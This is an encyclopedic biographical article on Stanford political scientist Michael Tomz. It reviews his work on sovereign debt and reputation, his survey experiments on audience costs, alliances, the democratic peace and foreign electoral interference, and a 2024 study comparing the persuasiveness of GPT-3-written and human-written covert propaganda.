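# Michael Tomz: political scientist and survey experimenter, from sovereign debt to AI-generated propaganda

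## Education, Stanford career and the book on sovereign debt

Michael Tomz is a political scientist at Stanford University who studies why governments keep their promises and how voters judge foreign policy. He often runs experiments inside opinion surveys, and that method brought him into debates about artificial intelligence. In 2024 he and four co-authors published a test of whether Americans found articles by GPT-3 as persuasive as those by foreign propagandists. GPT-3 is a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to generate new text in response to a prompt.

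Tomz earned a bachelor's degree in international relations at Georgetown University in 1992, a master's degree in politics at Oxford in 1994 and a doctorate in political science at Harvard in 2001, according to Stanford University's *Michael Tomz* page. His dissertation dealt with reputation and sovereign debt. His advisers were Jeffry Frieden, Lisa Martin and Gary King, according to the *Michael R. Tomz, Ph.D* entry on Neurotree, a site that records academic lineages. By 2007 Tomz was an assistant professor at Stanford. He had spent 2006–07 as a fellow of the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), and CASBS's *Michael R. Tomz* page lists three works from the fellowship: the book on sovereign debt, a paper with the economist Mark Wright on when countries default, and an experiment on audience costs, the approval that leaders lose at home when they make a threat and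 then back down.

He is now the William Bennett Munro Professor in Political Science. With Paul Sniderman he founded Stanford's Laboratory for the Study of American Values, known as the "Survey Lab", which he has co-directed since 2011. He has run the university's Center for American Democracy since 2019 and its Institute for Research in the Social Sciences since 2022, according to Stanford University's *Michael Tomz* profile at the institute. He probably still chairs the political science department. Stanford University's bulletin for 2021–22 listed him as chair, as did the department's page and his own homepage in the summer of 2026, but the institute's profile does not mention the post, and university biographies are often out of date.

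The International Studies Association gave Tomz its Karl Deutsch Award, which goes to the scholar who has contributed most to the study of international relations within ten years of earning a doctorate.

### Survey experiments and readable statistics

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign different information to respondents so that they can attribute differences in the answers to that information. One example in Stanford University's list of Tomz's publications is a 2023 study of NATO that he conducted with Jessica Weeks and Kirk Bansak. They asked 14,000 voters in 13 member countries to imagine a Russian attack. For each voter, they randomly selected which of four countries Russia attacked and whether that country belonged to NATO.

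An ordinary poll could ask people whether they think a country is in NATO and whether they would defend it. But people who know about alliances probably differ from those who don't in education, party and how closely they follow the news, and any of these could affect their willingness to fight. Random assignment removes this problem by making the two groups alike, on average, in every trait, including traits nobody thought to measure. The difference between their average answers therefore estimates the effect of the information, with some error from chance that shrinks as the sample grows. Even with randomization, though, the answers are only what people say on a questionnaire about a hypothetical war.

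It also does not stop researchers from searching their results for anything that looks significant. Someone who compares twenty unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one "significant" difference from luck alone. The remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Tomz and his colleagues did this for the propaganda study.

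Tomz contributed to statistical practice before he turned to experiments. In 2000 Gary King, Tomz and Jason Wittenberg published "Making the most of statistical analyses", and the three also wrote Clarify, a program that carries out the paper's advice. The paper addresses the problem that many statistical models produce coefficients on scales that are hard to interpret. In a logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes, a coefficient of 0.5 means a rise of 0.5 in the logarithm of the odds. That would raise a person's chance of voting from 50% to 62%, but from 5% to only 8%.

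Clarify does this translation by drawing many plausible sets of coefficients, centred on the estimates and spread out according to their margins of error. For each set, the program computes the quantity of interest, such as the probability that a 40-year-old graduate votes. The spread of the results shows how uncertain that probability is.

### Why governments repay foreign investors

Sovereign debt is money that a national government owes and that no court can easily force it to repay. Tomz and Wright (2013), in *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default*, ask why a government would ever honour debts to foreigners, and why foreigners would lend it money. The second question is serious because default is common. Their database, which starts in 1820, contains 248 defaults on foreign debt by 107 states. Governments with foreign debts spent 18% of the time in default.

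The standard economic answer comes from a 1981 model by Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz. In each period the government compares two options. If it repays, it has less to spend now but can borrow again. If it defaults, it keeps the money, but it loses access to foreign credit for some time and also loses a share of national output. It picks whichever is worth more:

V = max(V_repay, V_default)

Lenders anticipate the choice. For a bond that promises one unit next period they pay

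q = (1 − π) / (1 + r)

where π is the probability of default and r is the return on a safe investment. With r at 4% and π at 1%, the government pays about 5.1% interest. If π rises to 5%, it pays about 9.5%.

Lenders in this model know what sort of government they are dealing with. In *Reputation and International Cooperation*, Tomz (2007) drops that assumption. Governments differ in how much they care about future credit, and this can change when a new coalition takes power. Investors cannot observe it directly, so they have to infer it from what governments do. Tomz describes three types of borrower. "Stalwarts" pay in good times and bad. "Fair-weather" borrowers pay in good times but default in bad times. "Lemons" default even when they could easily pay.

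Investors therefore learn different things from a default in a boom than from one in a slump. Suppose an investor starts out thinking the three types equally likely, and every government acts exactly according to type. If a government defaults during a boom, the investor knows it is a lemon. If it defaults during a slump, the investor can rule out only a stalwart, which leaves the other two types at 50% each. A government that pays during a boom can't be a lemon, and one that pays during a slump must be a stalwart, since no other type would. Actual governments are less consistent and actual investors learn more slowly, but the inferences go in the same direction.

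In Tomz's account, a government's reputation changes when it behaves in ways investors did not expect. Investors have already priced in the chance that a fair-weather borrower will default in a depression, so its reputation suffers little when it does. The same default would seriously damage a stalwart's reputation. A fair-weather borrower that keeps paying through a depression improves its reputation. The idea that lenders forgive some defaults predates the book. In *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, Grossman and Van Huyck had already modelled loans on which both sides understand that the government will pay less in identifiably bad circumstances.

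In Tomz's account, new borrowers pay more because they have no record, so investors charge them for the average risk of the types of borrower they might be. To take invented numbers, suppose there is a four-in-five chance that a new government will never default, and a one-in-five chance that it is a lemon that defaults in any given year with probability 25%. The overall risk is 5%, which by the formula above means interest of 9.5%. If years of punctual payment persuade investors that the chance of a lemon is only one in twenty-five, the risk falls to 1% and the rate to 5.1%. The government therefore has a reason to pay even if nobody is organising a punishment, because its payments make later loans cheaper. It is hard to see why a newcomer's premium would fade in this way if governments repaid only for fear of a creditor's navy.

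Amador and Phelan (2021), in *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, built a formal model along similar lines. In it, a government's hidden type switches between one that cannot default and one that can, so no record, good or bad, permanently establishes its type.

Tomz tested the theory with material from archives in nine countries, covering three centuries of lending. The evidence on access to credit is strongest for the nineteenth century. Of 16 governments that defaulted between 1820 and 1870, only Greece managed to borrow while still in default. Greece stopped paying in 1826 and raised a new loan in 1833, but only after England, France and Russia agreed to guarantee it, so investors were trusting those three governments rather than Greece.

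Later evidence is less clear. Few countries borrowed abroad in the decades after the Second World War, whatever their repayment record, so it is hard to tell whether defaulters were shut out of lending. For more recent defaults, Tomz and Wright cite an estimate that governments took an average of 4.7 years to return to the market.

Interest rates are a harder test for the theory, as the gold standard era before 1914 shows. *How Are Sovereign Debtors Punished?* (Mitchener and Weidenmier 2004) reports estimates by Marc Flandreau and Frédéric Zumer of the extra interest that investors demanded from defaulters compared with British government bonds. This gap widened by 5 percentage points after a default. The penalty was 0.9 points one year after a settlement and 0.45 points after ten years.

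A government that owes £10 million at 5% pays £500,000 a year in interest. If it defaults and its creditors give up 40% of their claim, about the average loss in modern restructurings, it saves £200,000 a year. If it later borrows another £10 million, the penalty costs £90,000 a year at first and £45,000 a year a decade later. On these figures default saves money, and Flandreau and Zumer concluded that the penalty was too small to deter governments systematically.

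Some economists might reasonably object to relying too much on that comparison, because the penalty of 0.9 points applies to governments that had already settled. It leaves out the years when a defaulter could not borrow at any price, which might matter far more than the surcharge to a government with a war to finance.

Flandreau and Flores (2009), in *Bonds and Brands*, argue that investors knew so little about foreign governments that they relied on the reputation of the bank that issued the bonds, and paid more for bonds from a famous bank. A bank with a brand to protect has its own motive to turn bad borrowers away. This fits Tomz's premise that investors were short of information, but it implies that a few bankers, rather than the public, did much of the learning. *Categories, Creditworthiness, and Contagion*, a later article in *International Studies Quarterly*, qualifies the theory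 with evidence that professional investors also judge a government by countries they regard as its peers, such as those in the same region or with the same credit rating, which puts its reputation partly outside its control.

### Gunboats, trade sanctions and creditor cartels

In 1989 Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff argued that reputation alone cannot support lending to governments. A government that defaults can invest the money it would have paid to its creditors and draw on those savings in bad years. It then no longer needs loans to get through those years, so the threat of losing them does not deter default. The argument makes the strong assumption that the defaulter can hold savings abroad on good terms without its creditors seizing them. If that assumption holds, sovereign lending must depend on some penalty harsher than a bad reputation.

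Tomz devotes a chapter each to military force, trade sanctions and collective retaliation by lenders. He finds surprisingly little evidence that creditors used any of them to make governments pay.

Later and parallel research on trade mostly supports his argument. Andrew Rose found that trade between a defaulter and its creditors fell after modern defaults and stayed lower for about 15 years, which looks like a sanction. But a sanction should reduce trade with creditors in particular, and José Martinez and Guido Sandleris found no significant extra decline with creditors once they accounted for the defaulter's trade with everyone else. Mitchener and Weidenmier studied nearly 9,000 pairs of trading partners between 1870 and 1914 and found that trade fell after default only where creditor countries had used gunboats.

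Collective retaliation is harder to separate from reputation, because both end with a defaulter unable to borrow. If reputation is at work, each lender refuses because the loan looks like a bad bet, whereas in a cartel some lenders would like to make the loan but hold back out of solidarity or fear of the others. The Corporation of Foreign Bondholders, which British bondholders formed in 1868, had features of both. It published figures on governments' debts and tax revenues, which a lender worried about reputation would want to read. It also cooperated with associations in Paris and Berlin to keep defaulters out of the market, which looks like collusion. It is unclear whether this blockade kept out anyone to whom investors would otherwise have lent.

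The most serious published challenge concerns the use of force against defaulters. Mitchener and Weidenmier studied 78 countries and colonies under the gold standard and counted what they call "supersanctions", meaning military pressure or foreign control of a defaulter's finances. Gunboats blockaded Venezuela in 1902–03. Representatives of the creditor countries took over customs collection or fiscal administration in Egypt, Greece, Turkey and several other places, for 10.6 years on average. The probability of any foreign intervention was 6.2% across all years, while the probability of a supersanction was above 30% for a country in default. After a supersanction, the risk of default implied by bond prices fell by more than half.

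In the chapter on gunboats, Tomz answers that creditor governments used force mainly over other disputes. He reads the Venezuelan blockade as chiefly a response to harm done to British and German subjects and their property. Mitchener and Weidenmier partly concede the point about motives, observing that supersanctions seem to have been imposed on countries of strategic or military importance. Their 30% figure comes from a simple cross-tabulation of defaults and interventions, which does not separate interventions over debt from those over other issues. Civil war can also cause both default and intervention.

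The bond prices are harder to dismiss. They are good evidence that foreign control worked where creditors imposed it, but not that fear of it kept other governments paying. Similarly, British colonies borrowed in London at rates 1 to 1.75 percentage points below those of independent states, because investors thought them less likely to default. Tomz's dismissal of force therefore seems too strong for the decades before 1914. His case for reputation survives, since lending also has to be explained in periods when no creditor sent ships.

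### Defaults in good times and bad

Tomz's theory gives great weight to the state of the economy at the moment of default, so it matters how often governments default without an economic excuse. Tomz and Wright (2007), in *Do Countries Default in “Bad Times”?*, assembled data for 1820 to 2004. They counted a government as in default if it missed a payment beyond the grace period or pushed private creditors into terms worse than the original ones. They used a statistical procedure, the Hodrick-Prescott filter, to draw a smooth trend through each country's output, and classed years above the trend as good and years below it as bad. They dropped years in which a country had no foreign debt, since it could not have defaulted, which left 9,244 country-years and 169 defaults.

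The link between output and default was weak. The correlation was −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation and 0 would be none. About 62% of defaults began in bad years, but 47% of the years in which borrowers were not in default were also bad. On average, output was only 1.6 percentage points below trend when a default began. Severe recessions raised the risk, but not by much. Among countries with output more than 7% below trend, 4.3% began a default that year, compared with 2.3% of those more than 7% above it.

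Chile's history shows that a country can default in good times and keep paying in bad ones. It defaulted in 1826, 1880, 1931 and 1983. The last two defaults came in deep slumps, but output was above trend in 1826 and more than 10% above it in 1880. In 1921, with output more than 20% below trend, Chile kept paying. The 1880 default also shows the limits of using output as the measure, because Chile was at war with Peru and Bolivia, and a government can be desperate for money while the economy booms. Tomz and Wright suggest that government revenue or exports might track default better than total output.

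They then compared the record with simulations of the standard model, in which default serves as a kind of insurance against bad years. With permanent shocks to output, the correlation was about −0.2, more than twice as strong as in the data, and at least 85% of defaults began in bad years. With temporary shocks, every default began in a bad year, but defaults occurred only about once every two thousand years.

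Insurance therefore cannot fully explain default, which supports Tomz's argument. If governments defaulted only in slumps, investors would have no lemons to identify. Tomz and Wright note that many of the defaults without an economic excuse followed political upheavals, which brought to power new coalitions that favoured default for opportunistic or ideological reasons. The book describes this kind of hidden change in a government's preferences. Tomz and Wright also warn that reforms to make default less painful would help governments in real trouble but would tempt opportunists as well.

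The paper does not test how investors reacted, which is the most important part of the theory. Some evidence on this comes from Daniel Dias, Christine Richmond and a colleague, who found that governments regained access to credit faster after excusable defaults. Tomz and Wright cite this work in their 2013 review.

The weak correlation may partly reflect the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which uses later years as well as earlier ones to estimate the trend for a given year. If a long slump follows a default, it lowers the estimated trend and makes the year of the default look better than it did at the time. Argentina's output was 3% below trend when it defaulted in 1982, and 20% below by 1990. In *Do Countries Default in Bad Times?*, Panizza repeated the exercise with a method James Hamilton proposed in 2018, which removes the trend using only past values. The results were closer to the standard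 models. By that measure, fewer defaults happened in booms, so there is less for a theory of types to explain, and insurance accounts for more of the defaults.

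## Survey experiments on war, alliances and foreign interference

A leader who threatens war, like a government that wants a loan, has to convince others to believe a commitment that no court will enforce. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon suggested that voters can make such threats believable. If voters punish leaders who back down from public threats, bluffing is risky, so foreign opponents have more reason to take a threat seriously.

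Suppose that fighting is worth F to a leader, and that backing down is worth B before anyone counts the voters' reaction. After a public threat, backing down also brings an audience cost, a. The leader fights if

F > B − a

so a large enough audience cost can make a leader carry out a threat that would otherwise have been a bluff.

Audience costs, the domestic support leaders lose when they make a threat and then back down, are hard to measure from historical cases because leaders can anticipate them. In a hypothetical group of 100 leaders in a crisis, 60 would lose the next election if they backed down and 40 would not. The 60 make threats only when they are ready to fight. Most of the leaders who do back down therefore come from the other 40, and a historian who studies them will find that voters hardly cared.

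Alliances raise a similar problem because states tend to choose allies they already have reasons to defend, such as a shared enemy. If a state goes to war for an ally, it is hard to know whether the treaty made any difference. In a survey, Tomz could describe the same crisis to every respondent and vary only the threat or the treaty.

### Empty threats

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) reported the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. A national sample of 1,127 American adults read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Tomz randomly varied whether the invader had a dictator or an elected government, whether it wanted power or was pursuing an old feud, how strong its army was, and whether its victory would hurt the United States.

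Some respondents then read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and that it did. Others read that the president had threatened to push the invaders out but sent no troops when the invasion continued. In both versions the invader won and no American fought, so the only difference was what the president had said beforehand. About half of those who read about the empty threat disapproved of the president, compared with about a third of the others, a gap of roughly 16 percentage points.

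In further versions, the president escalated beyond words before backing down, and the penalty grew with the level of escalation. The penalty appeared under many background conditions and was especially clear among politically active citizens, whose opinions a president has most reason to fear. When Tomz asked people to explain their answers, those who objected to the empty threat mostly talked about the credibility of the country or its president. This fits his account of debt, though he treated this evidence as preliminary.

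Later experiments examined what voters were punishing. Jack Levy and colleagues, in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, reasoned that if voters dislike inconsistency, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Voters did, but less severely than they punished a president who abandoned a threat. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger found that part of the penalty in designs like Tomz's is for threatening force at all. A president incurs that part however the crisis ends, so it adds nothing to the threat's credibility and does not belong in *a*. The 16-point gap therefore probably overstates the incentive to follow through.

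People also care about the policy itself. Chaudoin (2012) told respondents that their leader had broken a trade agreement. Only those with no opinion on trade reacted much to the broken commitment, while convinced free traders and protectionists were fairly indifferent. If war works the same way, a leader whose supporters oppose a war can back down from a threat without losing much of their support.

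Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck raised a more basic objection in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*. Tomz had shown that presidents lose approval by backing down, but he had not compared this loss with the approval they would lose by going to war. In the notation above, he had measured a but not F. A president who expects to lose 16 points by backing down and 25 by fighting an unpopular war still has a political reason to back down, and a foreign government can work that out. Trager and Vavreck therefore measured approval after every possible outcome of the crisis, including war.

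Historians have been more sceptical. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs decided any of them. Other case studies have found that voters who opposed a war did not punish leaders for failing to start it, and that voters who cared about national honour did so whether or not anyone had issued a threat. Authoritarian governments threatened by democracies often did not think about the threats in the way the theory requires.

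The selection problem answers some of this, because a strong audience cost should leave few traces in the record. But a supporter of the theory could use the same argument to explain away almost any absence of evidence. It also does not address the finding about authoritarian opponents. Voters' disapproval can make a threat credible abroad only if the opponent knows about it, and a survey of Americans cannot establish that. The 2007 experiment is good evidence that many voters dislike empty threats, but much weaker evidence that this dislike helps leaders win crises.

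The first experiment dealt only with attitudes, one of three topics named in the title of Tomz (2009), *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs: Attitudes, Expectations, and Institutions*. *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2020), by Tomz, Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo, examined whether politicians expect to suffer for defying voters. The researchers described a crisis to members of the Israeli parliament and randomly varied what the public wanted. The parliamentarians were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and they believed that ignoring the public would be politically damaging. In companion experiments, Israeli and American citizens gave security policy about as much weight as economic policy when choosing between parties or candidates.

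The survey of parliamentarians is probably the best reply to the complaint that ordinary people's answers have no bearing on foreign policy. But it is still a survey, and the parliamentarians were also responding to an imagined crisis.

### Why voters hesitate to attack democracies

Democracies almost never fight each other, a pattern political scientists call the democratic peace. They do fight non-democracies, so voters' reluctance to bear the burdens of war cannot by itself explain the pattern. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) asked whether voters are particularly reluctant to attack other democracies.

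Samples of British and American adults read about a country on the brink of developing nuclear weapons, which was randomly described as a democracy or an autocracy. They then said whether their own country should attack its nuclear sites. In Britain, about 34% supported a strike on an autocracy and 21% a strike on a democracy. In the United States, the figures were about 53% and 42%. Follow-up questions suggested that respondents saw the democracy as less threatening and thought it more immoral to attack. Expectations about the cost of a strike, or its chance of success, mattered much less.

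Tomz and Weeks randomly assigned who read the word "democracy", but that did not control what else the word brought to mind. A reader might assume that a democracy is probably an ally or a trading partner, and treat it more leniently for that reason. The vignettes therefore also stated whether the country had a military alliance with the respondent's own, how much the two traded, and how strong its conventional forces were. This helps only with the traits that researchers think to mention.

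Race was not one of them, and Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy argued in *Separate but Unequal* that Americans who read "democracy" presume the country is mostly white. They argued that this presumption explains most of the reluctance to attack, especially among ethnocentric respondents. *Separate but Unequal* adapted the 2013 scenario, telling a third of respondents only whether the country was a democracy and the rest also whether its population was white or nonwhite.

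Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed their critics' data. They split the effect of democracy into two paths:

total effect = α × β + γ

Here α is how much the word "democracy" raises the belief that a country is white, β is how much that belief changes support for war, and γ is democracy's effect on support for war by all other routes. If either α or β is zero, race explains none of democracy's effect on support for war.

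To estimate α, Tomz and Weeks used an earlier survey by Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey, who had asked people to write down what they thought the country in the scenario was like. Coders read hundreds of entries and found no mention of skin colour. When people were asked directly, 16% thought a democracy was likely to be majority white, compared with 6% for a nondemocracy. If learning that a country is a democracy changes only ten people in a hundred's beliefs about its racial makeup, race would have to matter roughly ten times as much as democracy appears to, to produce the whole effect. Tomz and Weeks concede that people may think about race without writing it down or noticing, and suggest that future studies use tests of implicit bias.

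Rathbun and his co-authors had also reported that words for democracy and words for whiteness occur in similar contexts in English texts. That result depended on a short list of racial terms. When Tomz and Weeks substituted the categories and examples that the US government uses, the words for democracy were closer to the Black and Hispanic terms than to the white ones.

The critics' first experiment provides the evidence on β. When the vignette specified race, respondents were significantly less willing to attack a democracy than a nondemocracy (p = 0.02), but not significantly less willing to attack a white country than a nonwhite one (p = 0.15). Democracy lowered support for strikes by 0.31 points on the survey's scale when the vignette left race out and by 0.25 when it specified race. The difference of 0.06 is far from significant.

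That last comparison cannot settle the matter either way, because the published figures imply a margin of error on the 0.06 that runs from about −0.3 to 0.4. That range includes 0.31, the value at which race would explain everything. In the critics' second and larger survey, calling the country nonwhite did shrink the effect of democracy, by an amount just short of statistical significance. Stronger evidence for Tomz and Weeks is that democracy still reduced support for an attack after respondents had been told the country's race. Race may account for some of the democratic peace in public opinion, but the data do not support the claim that it accounts for most of it.

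### Defending NATO members

In *How membership in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization transforms public support*, Tomz, Weeks and Bansak (2023) applied the method to alliances. In May and June 2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, they surveyed about 1,000 voters in each of 12 European member countries and 2,352 in the United States in a preregistered study. Earlier work of this kind had covered only the United States.

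Each respondent considered two Russian attacks, one on Bosnia or Georgia and one on Finland or Sweden. In one scenario, chosen at random, the victim had joined NATO, and in the other it had not. Respondents then said whether their own country should use military force to defend the victim. On average, 45% favoured using force when the victim was outside NATO and 74% when it was a member. The increase was between 23 and 35 percentage points in each of the 13 countries.

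| Country attacked | Support outside NATO | Increase from membership |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnia or Georgia | 36–38% | 32–33 points |
| Finland or Sweden | 53–55% | about 25 points |

Tomz and colleagues use these results to distinguish how reliable an alliance is from how much it changes public support for defending a country. Voters were more willing to defend Finland and Sweden as NATO members than to defend Bosnia and Georgia as members, so a promise to Finland and Sweden is more reliable. But majorities in 9 of the 13 countries would have defended Finland and Sweden without any promise, whereas only one country had majority support for defending Bosnia and Georgia without one. On this evidence, admitting Finland in 2023 and Sweden in 2024 changed public opinion less than admitting Bosnia and Georgia would have.

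Membership raised support by 35 points among people who strongly agreed that NATO was good for their own country, and by less among those who doubted it. Tomz and colleagues infer that politicians who disparage NATO could weaken it by making voters less willing to defend its members. That is plausible, but they did not randomly assign opinions of NATO. Although they controlled for many other characteristics of respondents, people who like NATO may still differ from people who don't in ways they did not measure.

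Because the war was hypothetical, respondents faced no casualties or energy shortages, and no party leader was telling them to stay out. Some of this matters less because the finding is a difference between two groups. If everyone overstates their willingness to fight by 15 points, the difference is still correct. It would be wrong if people exaggerated more in one condition than in the other, and here they might, since it is easy to tell an interviewer that one's country keeps its promises.

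The wording may have encouraged this. Before the scenarios, respondents read that under the treaty the other members "will take all necessary actions, including the use of armed force". The treaty itself is looser, requiring each member to take "such action as it deems necessary". Tomz and colleagues answer that American research found similar effects with slightly different descriptions, and that commentators would remind voters of the treaty in a real crisis. The second point seems right, although other commentators would look for loopholes in the treaty.

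Tomz and colleagues also answer the objection that voters do not decide on wars. Membership mattered at least as much to respondents with high education, high income or a strong interest in politics, who more closely resemble the people in government. They also cite Kertzer's review of many paired studies, which found that elites and ordinary citizens respond to political situations in very similar ways. So the direction of the effect is probably right and the effect is probably large, but no questionnaire can establish whether 74% of voters would still favour fighting Russia after the first week of casualties.

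### Foreign help in elections

After Russia interfered in the 2016 American election, Tomz and Weeks began studying foreign governments' attempts to influence voters. In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, Tomz and Weeks (2020) described to survey respondents a presidential election in which a foreign country took sides. They varied the country, the candidate it favoured and the method it used. The mildest method was a public endorsement. Others included operations such as spreading false information or hacking voting machines, and threats about future relations.

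Even modest interference divided Americans by party. Respondents were more likely to condemn it, lose faith in democracy and want retaliation when the foreign power helped the other party than when it helped their own. Few wanted a military response, even when their own party was the target. Interference is therefore attractive to a hostile government, because it can divide Americans even if the favoured candidate loses, without provoking the demand for revenge that would follow an armed attack.

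In June 2019 President Trump told ABC News that he might accept information about an opponent from a foreign government, saying "I think I'd take it." In a *Washington Post* article, *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections*, Tomz and Weeks (2019) applied their experimental results to the debate that followed. But the experiments had dealt with what foreigners do, and the interview raised the question of what happens to a candidate who invites foreign interference.

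In a 2023 national survey, Tomz and Weeks tested whether voters would punish candidates for seeking foreign help. They published the results in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025 and summarise the study in *(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help to Win an Election?* Respondents read about a presidential candidate who asked a foreign country for an endorsement, political advertisements or an investigation of the opponent. The country was either an ally, such as Canada or Britain, or a non-ally, such as China or Russia. Some candidates offered a trade deal or a diplomatic visit in return. In some versions, party leaders defended the candidate or cast doubt on whether the request had happened, and the other party replied. Tomz and Weeks compared support for each candidate with support for the same candidate when the description mentioned no request.

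Even when they knew for certain that their party's candidate had sought foreign help, 73% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans still preferred that candidate. The Democratic figure is notable given the party's anger over Trump's 2019 call to Ukraine. Voters in both parties judged the same conduct much more harshly in an opponent. Some of the remaining quarter of partisans would have preferred someone else anyway, so the share who punished the candidate, measured by the fall from the baseline, was considerably smaller.

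Candidates lost less support if they approached an ally, offered nothing in return, were defended by prominent politicians, or if the facts were in dispute. A careful candidate could arrange most of these conditions. The voters who withdrew their support were moderates and members of the candidate's own party, since supporters of the other party would not have voted for the candidate anyway. Those who withdrew support thought the candidate less ethical, less competent and further from their own views on policy.

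Tomz and Weeks argue that this group, though small, could decide an election. That is true of a close race. If two in every hundred of a candidate's voters switch sides in an evenly split electorate, the candidate loses 49% to 51%. But the candidates in the vignettes were hypothetical. Voters who have followed a real politician for years have more reasons to make excuses, so the experiment may well overstate how many would defect. The survey also came four years after the Ukraine affair, and Tomz and Weeks say they do not know whether Americans were already this tolerant or learned it from their parties. Nor do they know whether voters elsewhere would react the same way, or whether people would forgive a candidate who sought foreign help against an opponent they saw as a danger to democracy.

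In both election studies, respondents learned about the foreign involvement from the questionnaire. Voters who never discover that a foreign government is behind what they are reading cannot condemn its involvement. These experiments did not measure whether such material changes their opinions.

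## The experiment on AI-generated propaganda

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) measured how much covert propaganda (articles that hide their state source) changes Americans' answers to survey questions. They also compared its effect with that of versions written by GPT-3. Tomz is the last of the paper's five authors.

### Who did the work and who paid

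*Prior Seed Grant Recipients*, a page from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), lists a 2020 project called "Automated Disinformation", with Tomz and the computer scientist Christopher Manning as co-principal investigators. An HAI seed grant paid for part of the work on the later paper, according to Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024). It was almost certainly the grant for this project, because the plan is so similar, though the entry doesn't name the paper. HAI gave each of that year's 34 projects up to $75,000, according to *Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) Announces 2020 Seed Grant Recipients* (2020), and Dalio Philanthropies supported the programme.

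Tomz and Manning proposed several experiments to compare GPT-3's text with known disinformation and with posts by people sharing their sincere beliefs, and to test whether learning what GPT-3 can do affects trust in the media. The paper reports only one experiment, which covers neither the sincere posts nor trust in the media. Manning is not an author of the paper.

Three of Tomz's co-authors worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory: Jason Chao, a master's student in computer science; Shelby Grossman, a research scholar; and Alex Stamos, a former director who had earlier been Facebook's chief security officer. Josh Goldstein, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, led the research, according to *Study: AI propaganda is dangerously persuasive* (Hanks, 2024). Goldstein and Grossman had already written together about disinformation. In October 2021 Grossman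 also took part in a workshop that informed *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), a report co-written by staff of OpenAI, which made GPT-3.

Tomz had been running survey experiments for well over a decade, so he probably played a large part in designing the experiment, though this is a guess. The grant is the clearest evidence of what he contributed.

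### Six topics and 8,221 respondents

The researchers began with six articles, 151 to 308 words long, that journalists or other researchers had traced to covert, probably state-aligned campaigns from Iran or Russia. They summarised the main claim of each article in one sentence, the thesis statement.

Three of the claims concerned Syria: that the United States faked reports of chemical weapons to justify attacking an air base, that it carried out attacks to gain control of an oil-rich region, and that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies. The other three were that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, that sanctions on Iran and Russia had helped the United States control European businesses and governments, and that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US-Mexico border. Several of these claims are false or debatable.

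The researchers then had the davinci version of GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. They prompted it with the original article's main point and examples of propaganda on other subjects, and rejected outputs only for being too short or too long. They used whole articles rather than social media posts to make the test harder, since language models typically did worse as texts got longer.

In December 2021, Tomz and his colleagues surveyed American adults through Lucid, a company that uses quotas to make its samples resemble the population. As preregistered, they excluded people who failed attention checks or finished in under three minutes, which left 8,221 respondents. Each respondent first rated four of the six thesis statements, chosen at random, without reading anything about them, then read one article on each of the other two topics and rated those statements.

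Everyone therefore gave answers both with and without an article. Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024) wrongly describes three separate groups, one of which read no propaganda at all. The actual design yields more data from the same sample, with about 33,000 answers without an article and 16,000 with one. The comparison is still fair because each person was randomly assigned the topics they read about.

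Stanford's Institutional Review Board approved the study, focusing on risks to the respondents, and a separate ethics board for AI research considered risks to society. After the survey, the researchers told respondents that the articles came from propaganda sources and might contain falsehoods. They argued that the paper was unlikely to give propagandists new ideas, because propagandists probably already knew what language models could do. That assumption was safer in 2024, when ChatGPT had been public for more than a year, than when they ran the survey.

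### How GPT-3 compared with the propagandists

Without an article, 24.4% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with the thesis statement. After the original propaganda 47.4% did, and after GPT-3's version 43.5%. To compare the two effects, one has to subtract the people who would have agreed anyway:

(43.5 − 24.4) / (47.4 − 24.4) = 19.1 / 23.0 ≈ 0.83

GPT-3's articles thus had about 83% of the effect of the originals. Simply dividing 43.5 by 47.4 gives 92%, which flatters the model.

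| What respondents read | Agreed | Rise over no article | Share of the original's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% | – | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points | 100% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% | 19.1 points | 83% |
| GPT-3, without off-topic articles | 45.6% | 21.2 points | 92% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts | 46.4% | 22.0 points | 96% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts and best article per topic | 52.7% | 28.3 points | 123% |

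The pattern was similar when the researchers used average scores on a five-point scale instead of the percentage who agreed. The effects varied little by party, ideology, news consumption or time spent on social media.

GPT-3's articles varied more from one to the next. Most did about as well as the original on the same topic, but one on Syrian oil and two on the border wall did significantly worse. A person who read all 18 articles found that two did not make the intended claim. Dropping those two raised agreement to 45.6%, and the difference from the originals was no longer statistically significant.

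*How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, a policy brief that Goldstein, Chao and colleagues published in September 2024, attributes the whole gap to the two stray articles. But removing them closed only 2.1 of the 3.9 points. The remaining 1.8 could be chance or a small real advantage for the human writers.

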